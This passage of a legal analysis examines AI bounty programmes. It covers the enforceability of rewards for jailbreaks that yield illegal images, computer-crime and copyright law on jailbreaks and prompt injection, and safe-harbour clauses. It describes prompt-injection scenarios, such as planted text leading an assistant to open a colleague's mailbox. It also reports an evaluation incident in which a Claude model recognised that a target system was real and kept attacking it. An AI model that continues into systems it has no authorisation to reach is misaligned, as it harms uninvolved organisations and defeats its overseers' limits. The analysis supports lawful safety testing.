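Under section 178, reproduced in *Restatement of Contracts, 2d, Sec. 178* (2025), a promise is unenforceable if legislation says so. It is also unenforceable if a public policy against enforcement "clearly" outweighs the interest in enforcing it. LibreTexts' *Bargains Made Illegal by Common Law* summarises what a court weighs:

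| In favour of enforcement | Against enforcement |
|---|---|
| What the parties justifiably expected | How strong the public policy is |
| What someone would lose if the court refused | Whether refusing would further that policy |
| Any special public interest in enforcing the term | How serious and deliberate the misconduct was |
| | How directly the misconduct is connected with the term |

A company can defend itself by arguing that a contract term is illegal, even if it wrote the term. In *Kaiser Steel v. Mullins* (1982), a steel company admitted that it had not complied with a clause about coal it purchased, but argued that the clause was illegal. Two lower courts ordered it to pay without deciding whether the clause was illegal. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the company was entitled to a decision on its defence.

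The company also can't waive the defence to protect its reputation. According to a court opinion reproduced in RVCC's *Legality*, a court that learns a contract is illegal has a duty not to enforce it. A judge could therefore raise the illegality even if both sides preferred to ignore it.

When only part of an agreement is unenforceable, Section 184, which the law firm Pillsbury quotes, lets a court enforce the rest for a party "who did not engage in serious misconduct", as long as the unenforceable part is not essential to the exchange. Lawyers call this severance. A court can also sever part of a single term if the party relying on the term obtained it in good faith and by fair dealing. The California Supreme Court has explained that an agreement fails completely if a court can't distinguish its lawful part from its unlawful part.

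### How English courts treat illegal performance

English courts have long struggled to decide when someone who breaks the law should lose their rights under a contract. In *St John Shipping v Rank* (1957), a ship's master overloaded his vessel, and a criminal court fined him £1,200. The extra cargo earned the shipowners £2,295, so they would still have gained £1,095 if they had paid his fine. The cargo owners refused to pay the extra £2,295.

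Mr Justice Devlin ordered them to pay. The shipowners had delivered the goods safely and had broken the law only in how they did it. He contrasted this with a contract that has "as its whole object the doing of the very act which the statute prohibits". Otherwise, he thought, a court should be very slow to decide that a statute takes away contractual rights, because businesses can easily break regulations without meaning any harm.

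In *Ashmore, Benson, Pease v Dawson* (1973), however, the Court of Appeal rejected a customer's claim for damage caused when an overloaded lorry toppled over. The customer's transport manager had watched the loading and knew that it was illegal, so the customer had taken part in the illegal performance of the contract.

The Court of Appeal returned to the problem in *ParkingEye Ltd v Somerfield Stores Ltd* (2012), a dispute about supermarket car parks. ParkingEye ran a system that recorded number plates and sent up to four letters to drivers who had overstayed. Its standard third and fourth letters were deceitful because they threatened legal action that ParkingEye had no authority to take. Somerfield ended its contract with ParkingEye early. When ParkingEye sued for its lost income, Somerfield argued that ParkingEye had always intended to send unlawful letters.

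ParkingEye kept its £350,000 in damages. As the law firm RPC points out in *Illegality*, the contract had not specified what the letters should look like, so ParkingEye could have performed it lawfully. ParkingEye had not set out to break the law and would have changed the letters if it had known about the legal problem. The letters were also a small part of what it did for Somerfield.

The current approach comes from the UK Supreme Court's *Patel v Mirza* (2016). Mr Patel gave Mr Mirza £620,000 to bet on bank shares using inside information, which is a crime. The information never came, so Mr Mirza placed no bets, but he kept the money. All nine justices agreed that Mr Patel should get it back.

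Lord Toulson, writing for five of them, said that a court should refuse a claim if allowing it would damage the integrity of the legal system. To decide that, it considers:

- the purpose of the law that the claimant broke, and whether refusing the claim would further it
- any other public policy that refusing the claim would affect
- whether refusal is a proportionate response, given that punishing crime is a job for the criminal courts

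A court judging proportionality may consider how serious the conduct was, how central it was to the contract, whether it was deliberate, and whether one side was much more to blame than the other.

Three justices objected that this mix of factors made the law less certain. St John's Chambers' *Illegality a new mess for the old one* (2018) takes its title from Lord Sumption's complaint about replacing one mess with another. Lord Toulson answered that the old law was already unpredictable, and that people planning illegal acts have a weaker claim to certainty than people doing ordinary business. That answer is less convincing for a tester who honestly doesn't know whether an image is illegal.

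None of these decisions concerns an AI bounty. Sponsors have tried to avoid paying prizes by challenging the legality of the offer itself. The smoke-ball company argued unsuccessfully that its promise to Mrs Carlill was a void bet. In *Las Vegas Hacienda v. Gibson* (1961), a Nevada hotel had offered $5,000 for a hole-in-one, then claimed that the prize was illegal gambling. The state's Supreme Court made it pay. Neither Mrs Carlill nor the golfer had broken the law to earn the money, so these cases offer little guidance on a tester who has. This section applies the general rules by analogy to the three versions of the £20,000 offer that follow.

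### If every qualifying image is unlawful

Suppose the company had instead offered £20,000 to anyone who made its model produce a sexual image of a child. No ordinary tester could lawfully do this, and the offer could not realistically be read to mean anything else. The whole object of the contract would be the act that the statute prohibits, so nobody could recover the reward.

A tester might argue under *Patel* that finding the flaw protects children, and that the company should not get a valuable report for nothing. Lord Toulson said there that rejecting ParkingEye's claim would have given Somerfield an "unjust reward". But ParkingEye's unlawful letters were incidental to its work, whereas this tester would be claiming payment for the criminal act itself. Parliament also requires a minister's authorisation for this kind of testing, and a court that awarded the money would reward the tester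 for bypassing that requirement. If the minister did authorise a tester and the regulations covered making and sending the image, that tester could perform lawfully and this objection would not apply.

If the company charged £50 to enter, a tester who paid and then withdrew should get the money back. Under *Patel*, people can generally recover money they paid for an unlawful purpose that was never carried out, because doing so undoes the transaction and doesn't let them profit from it. American law is also sympathetic to people who withdraw before anyone has carried out the illegal purpose, according to SAALCK's *Legality*.

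A tester who made the image has a weaker claim to the fee. Lord Toulson allowed for rare cases in which a court should refuse even repayment, and quoted a judge's 1801 remark about money paid to hire a murderer. A court might treat this offer as one of those cases.

The tester could also claim reasonable pay for the hours worked, without relying on the offer. In *Patel*, Lord Toulson approved an earlier decision, *Mohamed v Alaga*, in which an interpreter could claim reasonable pay for translating even though the law banned his agreement to share a solicitor's fees. But translating was lawful work that the court could separate from the banned agreement. The tester's hours went into producing an illegal image, so this claim would probably fail.

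If the company had already paid the £20,000, it might try to recover the money. Maitland Chambers' *Patel v Mirza* (2016) records that four of the justices would generally allow repayment even after both sides had carried out the deal, as long as the court could restore both to their original positions. That would be difficult here because the company can't return its knowledge of the flaw. The state might still take the money from the tester under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, which gives it wide powers to confiscate criminal proceeds, with or without a conviction.

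### If only some qualifying images are unlawful

This is the original offer. The tester with the gory picture should recover £20,000, because the lawful reading covers that picture.

If an American court refused to narrow the wording, severance should give the same result. The tester committed no misconduct, and each image is a separate way to earn the prize, so a court can easily distinguish the lawful ones. The offer promises the same sum for every image, so nothing in it would support an argument by the company that the illegal images were essential to the bargain because it cared about them most.

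Severance is more awkward in English law. After *Tillman*, a court must be able to delete the offending words without adding or changing any others, and without greatly changing the overall effect of the terms. No deletion from "any image our policy bans" would leave only the lawful images. If the usage policy is a list, however, a court might treat the list as part of the offer and strike out the item on sexual images of children. Severance may also be unnecessary, because under *Patel* the question is whether the court should grant the particular claim, and the tester with the gory picture has not broken any law.

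A tester who claims a reward for an illegal image gets nothing, either because the offer never covered the image or because the court won't enforce an offer that did. The tester has slightly more room to argue on the second ground, because the court has to weigh the circumstances, but the crime is so serious and so central to the claim that the result should be the same.

Harder cases lie between these two. Suppose a tester asks only for gore, and the model returns a gory picture and an illegal image that the tester didn't want. The claim for the gory picture should survive because the tester neither intended nor relied on the illegal result. If the tester had deliberately made both images but claimed only for the gory one, the company would have a better argument against paying. The claim might still succeed because it wouldn't depend on the crime, but few judges would be eager to allow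 it.

The student with the restrictive visa would probably recover the prize. An older statement of the English rules, which Lord Toulson quoted and declined to follow, would have barred a claim by anyone who performed a contract illegally, however minor the offence. Under *Patel*, a court would ask whether denying the student £20,000 was a proportionate response to a breach that had nothing to do with the image. Immigration law already has its own penalties. The company could fairly argue that refusing payment would discourage illegal work, but that argument is weak for a single prize.

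The company might also have an unlawful purpose of its own, such as selling the pictures for use in blackmail. A tester who knew nothing about this should not lose the reward. A working paper from UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that drafts model rules for private law, proposed that an innocent party in this position should keep "the normal rights of a contracting party".

### If the image is lawful for the sponsor but not for the tester

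Suppose a company in New York offers a reward for a fake nude image of a celebrity. Making one without the celebrity's consent is normally a crime in England but not under US federal law. A tester in New York could claim the reward if state law doesn't forbid making the image either and sending it privately to the company is also lawful.

The preference for a lawful reading helps less here because it doesn't settle whose law matters. The company could say that its offer excluded anyone who would break the law where they live. The tester could reply that the offer was open to the world and covered conduct lawful where the company wrote it. The company's view seems better, because a reader in London would not normally take an announcement from New York as an invitation to commit an English offence.

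The London tester would face the same difficulty at the second stage. English courts apply their own criminal law, and making the image is central to the claim. American courts usually refuse to enforce a contract that is illegal where it is to be performed, under a rule in a separate Restatement on conflict of laws. Choosing New York law for the contract would not change what English criminal law forbids.

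*Holman v Johnson* (1775) shows who might still have a claim when the law differs across a border. A seller in Dunkirk supplied goods to a buyer he knew would smuggle them into England. Lord Mansfield let the seller recover the price because he had taken no part in the smuggling. The decision favours the party who has done nothing illegal, so it does not favour the London tester.

A tester who didn't know the English rule deserves more sympathy than one who made a sexual image of a child. Under *Patel*, a court can consider that the tester acted less deliberately and that the company, which could have taken legal advice, was more to blame. That might be enough to recover an entry fee, but probably not the reward, since ignorance of the law is not normally a defence to the crime itself. American courts also allow restitution to someone who was "excusably ignorant" that a promise violated public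 policy, but restitution returns only what the tester gave the company, not the prize.

The table sets out the likely results.

| Version of the offer | Tester who made an unlawful image | Tester who made a lawful image | Entry fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every qualifying image is unlawful | No reward | Has not met the terms | Recoverable after withdrawing; doubtful after making the image |
| Only some are unlawful | No reward | Full reward | Covers a real chance to win, so normally no refund |
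| Lawful for the sponsor, unlawful where the tester lives | Probably no reward | Full reward for a tester whose own law allows the image | Reasonable claim if the tester didn't know the law |

### The sponsor's liability for encouraging an offence

Contract law gives sponsors little reason to correct an offer that is too wide, though criminal law poses a more serious risk. Legislation sometimes penalises a particular unlawful term, but Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *Deterring Unenforceable Terms*, points out that there is no general penalty for including one. Usually, a court just won't enforce the term. A company whose offer literally covered criminal images could therefore refuse to pay for them and keep using the same wording.

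In England, section 44 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 makes it an offence to do something capable of encouraging a crime with the intention of encouraging it. Section 45 covers someone who believes both that the crime will be committed and that their own act will encourage it. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone went on to commit the crime. The maximum sentence is generally the same as for the crime encouraged.

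An offer that openly asks for a sexual image of a child would be hard to defend. Even if the company wanted to make its model safer, it would still have intended to encourage the act. Section 50 gives a defence to a person who acted reasonably. In applying it, a court considers how serious the encouraged offence was and what purpose and authority the defendant claims to have had. A company without a minister's authorisation would have a weak claim to authority, and it would be asking strangers to commit a very serious offence.

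The original £20,000 offer carries less legal risk for the company. Section 44 requires intention, and a foreseeable risk that someone will take the words literally is not enough to prove it. Section 45 requires a belief that the crime will happen, and a company that forgot about illegal images had no such belief. But if a tester sends one in and the company leaves the wording unchanged, prosecutors can argue that it knew what its offer was encouraging, especially if it pays the tester.

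English law can apply to a sponsor in New York, because the 2007 Act can cover a person anywhere who knows or believes that the act they encourage might take place in England or Wales. The sponsor would be most at risk if it accepted a tester with a London address and asked them for an image that is illegal to make there. English prosecutors might find it difficult to bring an American company to court, but its UK staff and offices would be easier to take action against.

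US federal law treats a person who induces or procures a federal crime as if they had committed it themselves. Prosecutors must prove that the person intended the crime to succeed and that someone committed it. The general federal law on solicitation covers only violent crimes, but § 2252A separately forbids soliciting material in a way that reflects a belief that it contains an obscene image of a minor, or an image of a real child, engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The Supreme Court upheld that rule in *United States v. Williams* (2008). A public offer to pay for such images could break it even if nobody replied. An offer to pay for "any image our policy bans" does not mention children, so the necessary belief would be much harder to prove.

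These risks should affect how a company defends a claim for the reward. If it argues that it invited only lawful images, it has to pay the tester with the gory picture, but it can consistently deny having encouraged a crime. If it argues that its offer was illegal from the start, it might save £20,000 but give prosecutors a written statement that it had offered to pay the public to commit an offence.

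## What a company's permission changes in computer-crime and copyright law

Computer-crime law mainly punishes people who get into a system without authorisation, so there is usually no access offence if whoever controls the system agrees beforehand. A company can therefore make it lawful to break into its own servers, but it can't make it lawful to produce a sexual image of a child.

### What authorisation covers

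Companies often authorise people without using the word. A chatbot company authorises customers by letting them open accounts, and testers by publishing terms that invite particular tests. The table shows what a sponsor's permission covers.

| What the tester does | Effect of the sponsor's permission |
|---|---|
| Gets into the sponsor's own systems | Removes the access offence, if the sponsor gave permission beforehand |
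| Gets round a technical lock on copyrighted software | Removes the violation, if the sponsor owns the copyright |
| Makes, keeps or shares unlawful output | None |
| Gets into another company's systems | None, unless that company also agrees |

Permission for one kind of access doesn't extend to every other kind. The £20,000 offer invites prompts, so it wouldn't authorise a tester to break into the company's servers and switch off a filter. Anthropic permits testing under a dedicated model alias, so the same prompts sent from a personal account might not be covered.

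### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act after *Van Buren*

The main American computer-crime statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Congress passed it in 1986 to deal with "the technologically sophisticated criminal who breaks into computerized data files", a phrase that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes in a critical account of the Act's growth. The provision most relevant to testers makes it an offence to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". The Act can cover any computer connected to the internet, and it has no exemption for research.

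For years, many courts thought that people exceeded their authorised access whenever they used a system in a way its owner had forbidden. The Act also allows private lawsuits, so website owners could sue people under it merely for breaking their terms of service, as *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) explains.

The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but his department's rules allowed him to use the database only for police work. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not violated the CFAA. Justice Barrett wrote that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer, such as files, folders or databases, that are off limits to them, so someone who is allowed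 to open a database doesn't commit this offence by opening it for a bad reason.

She compared the test to a gate that is either up or down. In a footnote, she left open whether the gate must be a technical barrier, such as a password, or can also be a rule in a contract or policy. A company might still argue that its terms of service put part of its system off limits altogether.

### Whether a jailbreak is unauthorised access

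Someone who opens an account with a public chatbot and types in a forbidden prompt is misusing a system they have permission to use. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, such misuse does not violate the CFAA after *Van Buren*.

Kendra Albert, a technology lawyer, has taken a similar view of security research in general. In a guide written with Sunoo Park and quoted in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025), Albert said that researchers do not violate the Act if everything they reach is either public or open to credentials issued to them. The guide also said that research on a person's own devices does not violate the Act, which would cover a tester who downloads a model and runs it on their own laptop.

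Attacks on AI are harder to classify. Albert, Jonathon Penney, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and Bruce Schneier examined them in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), before the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren*. They pointed out that "exceeds authorized access" could apply to a user who was allowed to query a machine-learning system but did something further to get information out of it. Courts in different regions disagreed about the Act, so whether an attack was legal could depend on where it happened. Albert and colleagues expected the Supreme Court to adopt the narrower reading and thought this would lead to more secure systems in the long run.

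The Court did adopt it, but Albert, Penney and Kumar returned to the problem in 2024 in *Ignore Safety Directions: Violate the CFAA?* In 2025, *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* still described the Act's application to attacks on AI as "a significant open question", citing Albert and colleagues.

A safeguard such as a classifier is a little like a gate, because it is a technical barrier that a jailbreak is meant to get past, but the comparison seems weak for an ordinary jailbreak. The gates in *Van Buren* kept people out of stored information, whereas a refused answer isn't stored anywhere, because the model never composed it. The tester also reaches the same model through the same account whether or not the model refuses.

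The comparison is stronger when an attack reaches something that already existed. Suppose a tester plants text in a document, and an office assistant built on a language model follows it and opens a colleague's mailbox. The tester had no right to read that mailbox, and using the assistant to open it doesn't obviously change that. Extracting a company's hidden instructions to its model falls between these examples, because the instructions exist before the attack but the company has placed them in a system designed to answer the tester's questions.

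Another part of the CFAA punishes a person who knowingly sends a command or code and intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. This offence does not depend on whether the person had access, so *Van Buren* helps testers less here. Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. A jailbreak that affects only the tester's own conversation would rarely cause damage, but a hijacked agent that deletes a customer's files could.

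A tester who opens a new account after the company closes their first one also takes a bigger legal risk than a tester whose original account is still open. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, held that breaking a website's terms did not by itself violate the CFAA. But Power Ventures kept using Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop, and the court held that this later access was unauthorised.

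For testing by prompt, a bounty's written permission is most useful as evidence that the company has agreed to activity its automated systems might treat as abuse. It may add little to what *Van Buren* already allows.

### *United States v. Sullivan* and permission after the event

A tester who has exceeded their permission might ask the sponsor to approve the access afterwards. In *USA v. Sullivan*, McKeown (2025) considered for the Ninth Circuit whether such approval is legally valid, in a case where Uber had tried to turn a data theft into a bug bounty.

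In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, was investigating Uber's data security after an earlier breach. That October, hackers used stolen credentials to download the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, had recently testified to the FTC, but he and his team did not tell it about the new breach. They tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 through Uber's bounty programme. In return, the hackers agreed to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the hack as research.

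Uber's next chief executive discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public. One of the hackers pleaded guilty to violating the CFAA. A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of concealing a known felony.

Sullivan's appeal against the misprision conviction depended partly on whether Uber's agreement had made the hackers' access lawful. If it had, there would have been no felony to conceal. The *US v. Sullivan 9th Cir Opening Brief* (2024) argued that the CFAA lets computer owners decide "when and on what terms to authorize access". This argument is somewhat persuasive, since the owner's consent normally makes access lawful.

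The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument because "without authorization" in the Act modifies the present-tense verb "accesses", so a court must ask whether the person had permission at the time of access. The hackers had no permission then, and McKeown wrote that their illegal conduct "could not be laundered through an NDA".

She also explained that letting companies change their permission retroactively would harm bounty programmes. A company could approve a researcher's work and later turn it into a crime. Hackers would also have a reason to steal data first and then demand a bounty agreement as part of the ransom.

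The same rule protects testers when a sponsor narrows its programme. If someone tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's permission on July 26, that testing did not become unauthorised when the model went out of scope after July 27. The rule does not protect someone who strays into a server that the programme never covered. The sponsor can forgive the tester, and prosecutors may then lose interest, but the access was still unauthorised when it happened.

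*Sullivan* did not decide how much protection a real bounty provides. Nobody claimed that Uber had authorised the hackers beforehand, and McKeown expressly left open whether a bounty programme can give "qualified researchers" prior authorisation to access protected computers. A no would be surprising, because her own example of the harm from retroactive changes involves a researcher whose access had been authorised. Other federal appeals courts can disagree with the Ninth Circuit, though its territory includes California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. The *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) shows that Sullivan asked the Supreme Court to hear the case in March.

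### The Justice Department's charging policy

In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, which gives some protection to unauthorised testing. Longpre and colleagues extended the policy's definition of good-faith research to AI. Looking for flaws to extort money from a system's owner doesn't count as good faith. The policy also tells prosecutors not to treat a breach of a website's terms of service alone as exceeding authorised access.

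The policy is an instruction from the Department to its own lawyers, so even researchers who act in good faith face legal risk. It doesn't bind state prosecutors, who enforce their states' own computer-crime laws. A company that has suffered a loss, usually of at least $5,000 within a year, can still bring a civil claim under the CFAA. A defendant can't have a federal case dismissed just because the prosecutor ignored the policy. The Department could also withdraw the policy within the five years that federal prosecutors generally have to bring charges.

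AI testing creates a further problem because the definition concerns security flaws. In its *OSTP AI Comments* (2025), HackerOne told the White House science office that the policy didn't explicitly cover testing for other harms, such as bias, and that the Department should add good-faith AI research to it. HackerOne runs bounty programmes and would benefit from the change, but its reading of the policy is fair, since dangerous biological advice from a chatbot, for example, may not involve a security flaw.

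This gap may matter less for most prompting than HackerOne suggests, because *Van Buren* probably puts the conduct outside the CFAA. It matters more for tests of agents, where the access itself may be unauthorised and the tester needs the policy's protection.

### Sections 1 and 17 of the Computer Misuse Act

UK law starts from a similar idea but defines permission more fully. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if they cause a computer to perform any function with the intention of securing access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Under section 17, access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control access "of the kind in question" and does not have consent from somebody who is.

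Suppose a tester honestly but wrongly thought the £20,000 offer invited people to break into the company's servers. Section 17 would still make the access unauthorised, because the company had consented only to prompts. But the tester would have a defence to the section 1 charge, because they didn't know they lacked permission. A jury might find it hard to believe that an experienced security researcher had made such a mistake.

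English courts have faced a question similar to the one in *Van Buren*. In *DPP v Bignell* (1998), two police officers obtained car details from the police national computer for private reasons, and the court held that they had not committed the section 1 offence. The House of Lords took a stricter approach the next year in a case about Joan Ojomo, an American Express employee in Florida. She was allowed to view the customer accounts assigned to her, but she viewed others and passed on the details for use in fraud. The Lords held that permission to view some accounts did not give her permission to view the rest. They thought the result in *Bignell* was probably right but disagreed with part of the reasoning.

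Neither case settles whether a jailbreak is an offence. A tester can argue that the company consented to prompts and only objects to the answers, but the company can reply that its consent to prompts "of the kind in question" never included attempts to defeat its safeguards. The tester's argument seems better when the tester uses an ordinary account, but the UK has no equivalent of *Van Buren* to support it. A bounty page that clearly invites jailbreaks therefore matters more to a tester in the UK than to one in the US.

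UK law also has no general defence for good-faith security research. Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* reported that in December 2025 Dan Jarvis, the security minister, promised a statutory defence for people who find and report vulnerabilities, as long as they follow certain safeguards. In a parliamentary committee debate in February 2026, Ben Spencer proposed a weaker measure for the opposition, which would require ministers to review the need for a defence within a year (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026).

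The government then announced in May's King's Speech, which sets out its legislative plans, that it would reform the Act through a National Security Bill. The CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* called this a turning point. But The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported that, according to people briefed on the details, the defence would be so narrow that most security researchers would be no better off. Parliament had not passed the defence at that stage, so testers could not rely on it.

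Even a generous defence for reporting vulnerabilities might miss model-safety testing, for the same reason that the American charging policy does.

### The copyright ban on getting round technical locks

American copyright law separately prohibits circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work (17 U.S.C. § 1201, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998). Cracking the encryption on a DVD, the usual example, can be illegal even if the person never copies the film.

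Under § 1201, circumvention means getting round a technological protection measure "without the authority of the copyright owner", so a sponsor can permit it for software that the sponsor owns. This permission is particularly important to bounty hunters because wilfully violating § 1201 for private financial gain is a crime, and someone trying to win $50,000 hopes to gain financially.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. One already covers good-faith security research on computer programs. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. His proposal also covered sharing the findings and methods, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023). The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024)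 records that the council, along with Shayne Longpre and other academic researchers, supported a broader exemption for studying whether AI is trustworthy, "not limited to security or safety".

The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption in October 2024. Shira Perlmutter, who then ran the Copyright Office, said that the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their own platforms, and that an exemption from copyright law "would not ameliorate their concerns" (Levy, *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*). For example, a company could suspend a researcher's account even if § 1201 did not exist.

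The refusal came with some good news for testers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the Office said several common techniques do not by themselves violate § 1201, including prompt injection, using jailbreak prompts, and opening a new account after someone loses an old one because of their research. This makes sense for jailbreaks, because getting a different answer from a model doesn't unlock a copy of its software.

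Opening a new account after a ban could still be unauthorised access under the CFAA, as *Power Ventures* suggests, even if it passes the copyright test. The Copyright Office's statement may also be little help to someone trying to extract a model's parameters, which are more plausibly protected software. In *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, HackerOne welcomed the reduced risk but said the decision fell short of the full protection researchers had requested.

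The U.S. Copyright Office has begun the next round of exemptions. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* gives August 24, 2026 as the deadline for petitions. On October 28 the Office announced that it would recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will consider afresh. Its *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* includes good-faith security research, so that exemption should continue until October 2030 if the Librarian accepts the recommendation.

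It is unclear whether anyone has asked again for an AI research exemption. The Office has grouped the requests for new, expanded or contested exemptions into ten classes, but its summary of the proceeding does not list their subjects. Supporters of each class have until December 7 to submit evidence, and opponents have until February 22, 2027. Any new exemption would not protect testing done before it takes effect.

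### When an agent reaches somebody else's server

Permission becomes harder to manage when the model under test can act on the internet. A sponsor can authorise a tester to hijack its shopping agent, but not to use that agent to break into a shop's customer database. Under section 17 of the Computer Misuse Act, consent has to come from someone entitled to control the access, which here means the shop. The CFAA leads to the same result. A sponsor that rents its servers from a cloud company can usually authorise tests of its own software but not attacks on the cloud company's systems.

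Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows how testing can lead to unauthorised access without anybody intending it. On July 30 the company disclosed that Claude models had gained such access to the systems of three real organisations during security evaluations. These evaluations were not bounties, and Irregular, an outside company, had supplied the test environments.

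In each exercise, Claude had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional network. Anthropic's instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where it could look. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model might have gone online and found six in which a model had reached real organisations' systems.

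The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its target had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic warned against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents.

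Anthropic and Irregular could give Claude permission to attack the fictional companies, because Irregular had created them, but they could not authorise access to the three organisations, which had not agreed to anything. The two that Anthropic was initially able to contact had not noticed the activity.

This doesn't mean that anyone at Anthropic committed a crime. The CFAA requires intentional access without authorisation, and section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised. Anthropic's staff believed that the test environment was sealed. A prosecutor would struggle to show that they intended a model to enter systems they thought it couldn't reach, and neither statute allows the model to be prosecuted instead. An organisation could still bring a civil claim for carelessness, which doesn't require proof that anyone intended a break-in.

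Suppose a bounty tester is watching an agent when it starts exploring a server that is not on the list of permitted targets, and the tester sees a real company's name on the screen. Stopping the agent then would support the tester's claim that the access was accidental, while letting it continue would make that claim much harder to believe. The sponsor's invitation would be no defence because the sponsor doesn't control the server.

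Anthropic thought Claude would probably not have gone online if its instructions had clearly specified which systems were in and out of scope. That seems plausible for the model that stopped when it recognised a real target, but it is less reassuring for Opus 4.7, which recognised one and kept going. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* notes that OpenAI had disclosed a breach of Hugging Face's systems nine days earlier. The law firm thought the two disclosures showed that the risk was real but did not establish an industry pattern. A sponsor that lets testers run agents therefore has to control which systems the agents can reach, because it cannot authorise access to systems that belong to others.

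## What a safe-harbour clause promises and whom it binds

A tester who has a sponsor's permission may still worry that the sponsor will later sue, call the police or close the tester's account. A safe-harbour clause is meant to rule out some of these responses, but the wording varies a good deal between sponsors.

### HackerOne's AI research statement

HackerOne has published two standard clauses that sponsors on its platform can adopt. It introduced one for security research in 2022 and announced another for AI research in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026).

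Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, the sponsor declares that good-faith AI research is "authorized activity". This is worth more than a promise not to sue, because authorisation can decide whether access to a computer is an offence at all. The sponsor also commits to three things:

- It exempts the research, "on a limited basis", from any terms of service or usage policy that would interfere with it.
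- It will not sue the tester or report them, even for bypassing the technology that protects the AI system.
- If somebody else takes legal action and the tester asks for help, it will take steps to make known that the research was in good faith.

Usage policies often ban the testing that a bounty invites, and the exemption addresses this conflict. "On a limited basis" presumably means that the exemption covers only the research, not the tester's other uses of the account.

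These commitments apply only to systems the sponsor owns or controls, and only to research that the tester reports while the programme is active. Read literally, the second condition excludes someone who tests for a month, finds nothing and so sends no report. It may also exclude someone who tests on the programme's last day and reports the next morning. A court might well read the condition more generously, but a tester who finds nothing would avoid the dispute by sending a short report of the tests.

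HackerOne's definition of good-faith AI research closely follows the Justice Department's definition for computer security, but it covers any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". HackerOne gives four examples of conduct that may fall outside the definition: withholding findings until someone pays, doing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, and copying a system to build a competing product.

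Testers can still claim a bounty despite the example about payment, because someone who submits a jailbreak and asks for the advertised reward has withheld nothing. A tester who emails the sponsor to say that they have a jailbreak, and names a price for revealing it, is probably withholding information.

HackerOne's definition of security research requires the person to access a computer "solely" to deal with a security flaw or vulnerability. The AI definition drops "solely" and adds unintended outcomes, so it can cover a jailbreak that exposes no security flaw. But it is narrower in requiring that the research primarily benefit the system under test or its users, whereas security research can aim to protect a whole class of products. A researcher who tests one chatbot mainly to learn about chatbots in general therefore fits the security definition better.

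New HackerOne programmes get the security statement by default, but a sponsor has to choose the AI statement. Adopting it doesn't change the programme's scope, so a tester may be protected for a jailbreak that earns no reward. HackerOne suggests that clear authorisation can also help the sponsor show that a tester's access was not a data breach reportable under privacy law.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

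In the November 2025 version of its security bounty rules, OpenAI authorised testing that followed the policy and promised safe harbour for vulnerability research. It made the same promise for "model issues research", although jailbreaks earned no reward. It also told people to test only "in-scope systems" and called problems with model content "strictly out of scope". The sensible reading is that ChatGPT was a system people could test, even for jailbreaks, because otherwise the promise to model researchers would have been worthless.

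OpenAI based that policy on the work of disclose.io, a project that publishes standard disclosure terms. The project's template, *Safe Harbor*, authorises research under anti-hacking and anti-circumvention laws and waives conflicting terms of service. Companies can edit the template, so a tester can't assume that OpenAI's promise matches it.

The public pages for OpenAI's bio bounty and safety bounty contain no safe-harbour wording, though the detailed rules for each programme may include some.

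Anthropic's promise is narrower. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the company will not pursue legal action against someone who, "in our sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. But the policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic makes the same promise in its public security bounty, but jailbreaks are out of scope there, so a jailbreak tester can't safely rely on either promise.

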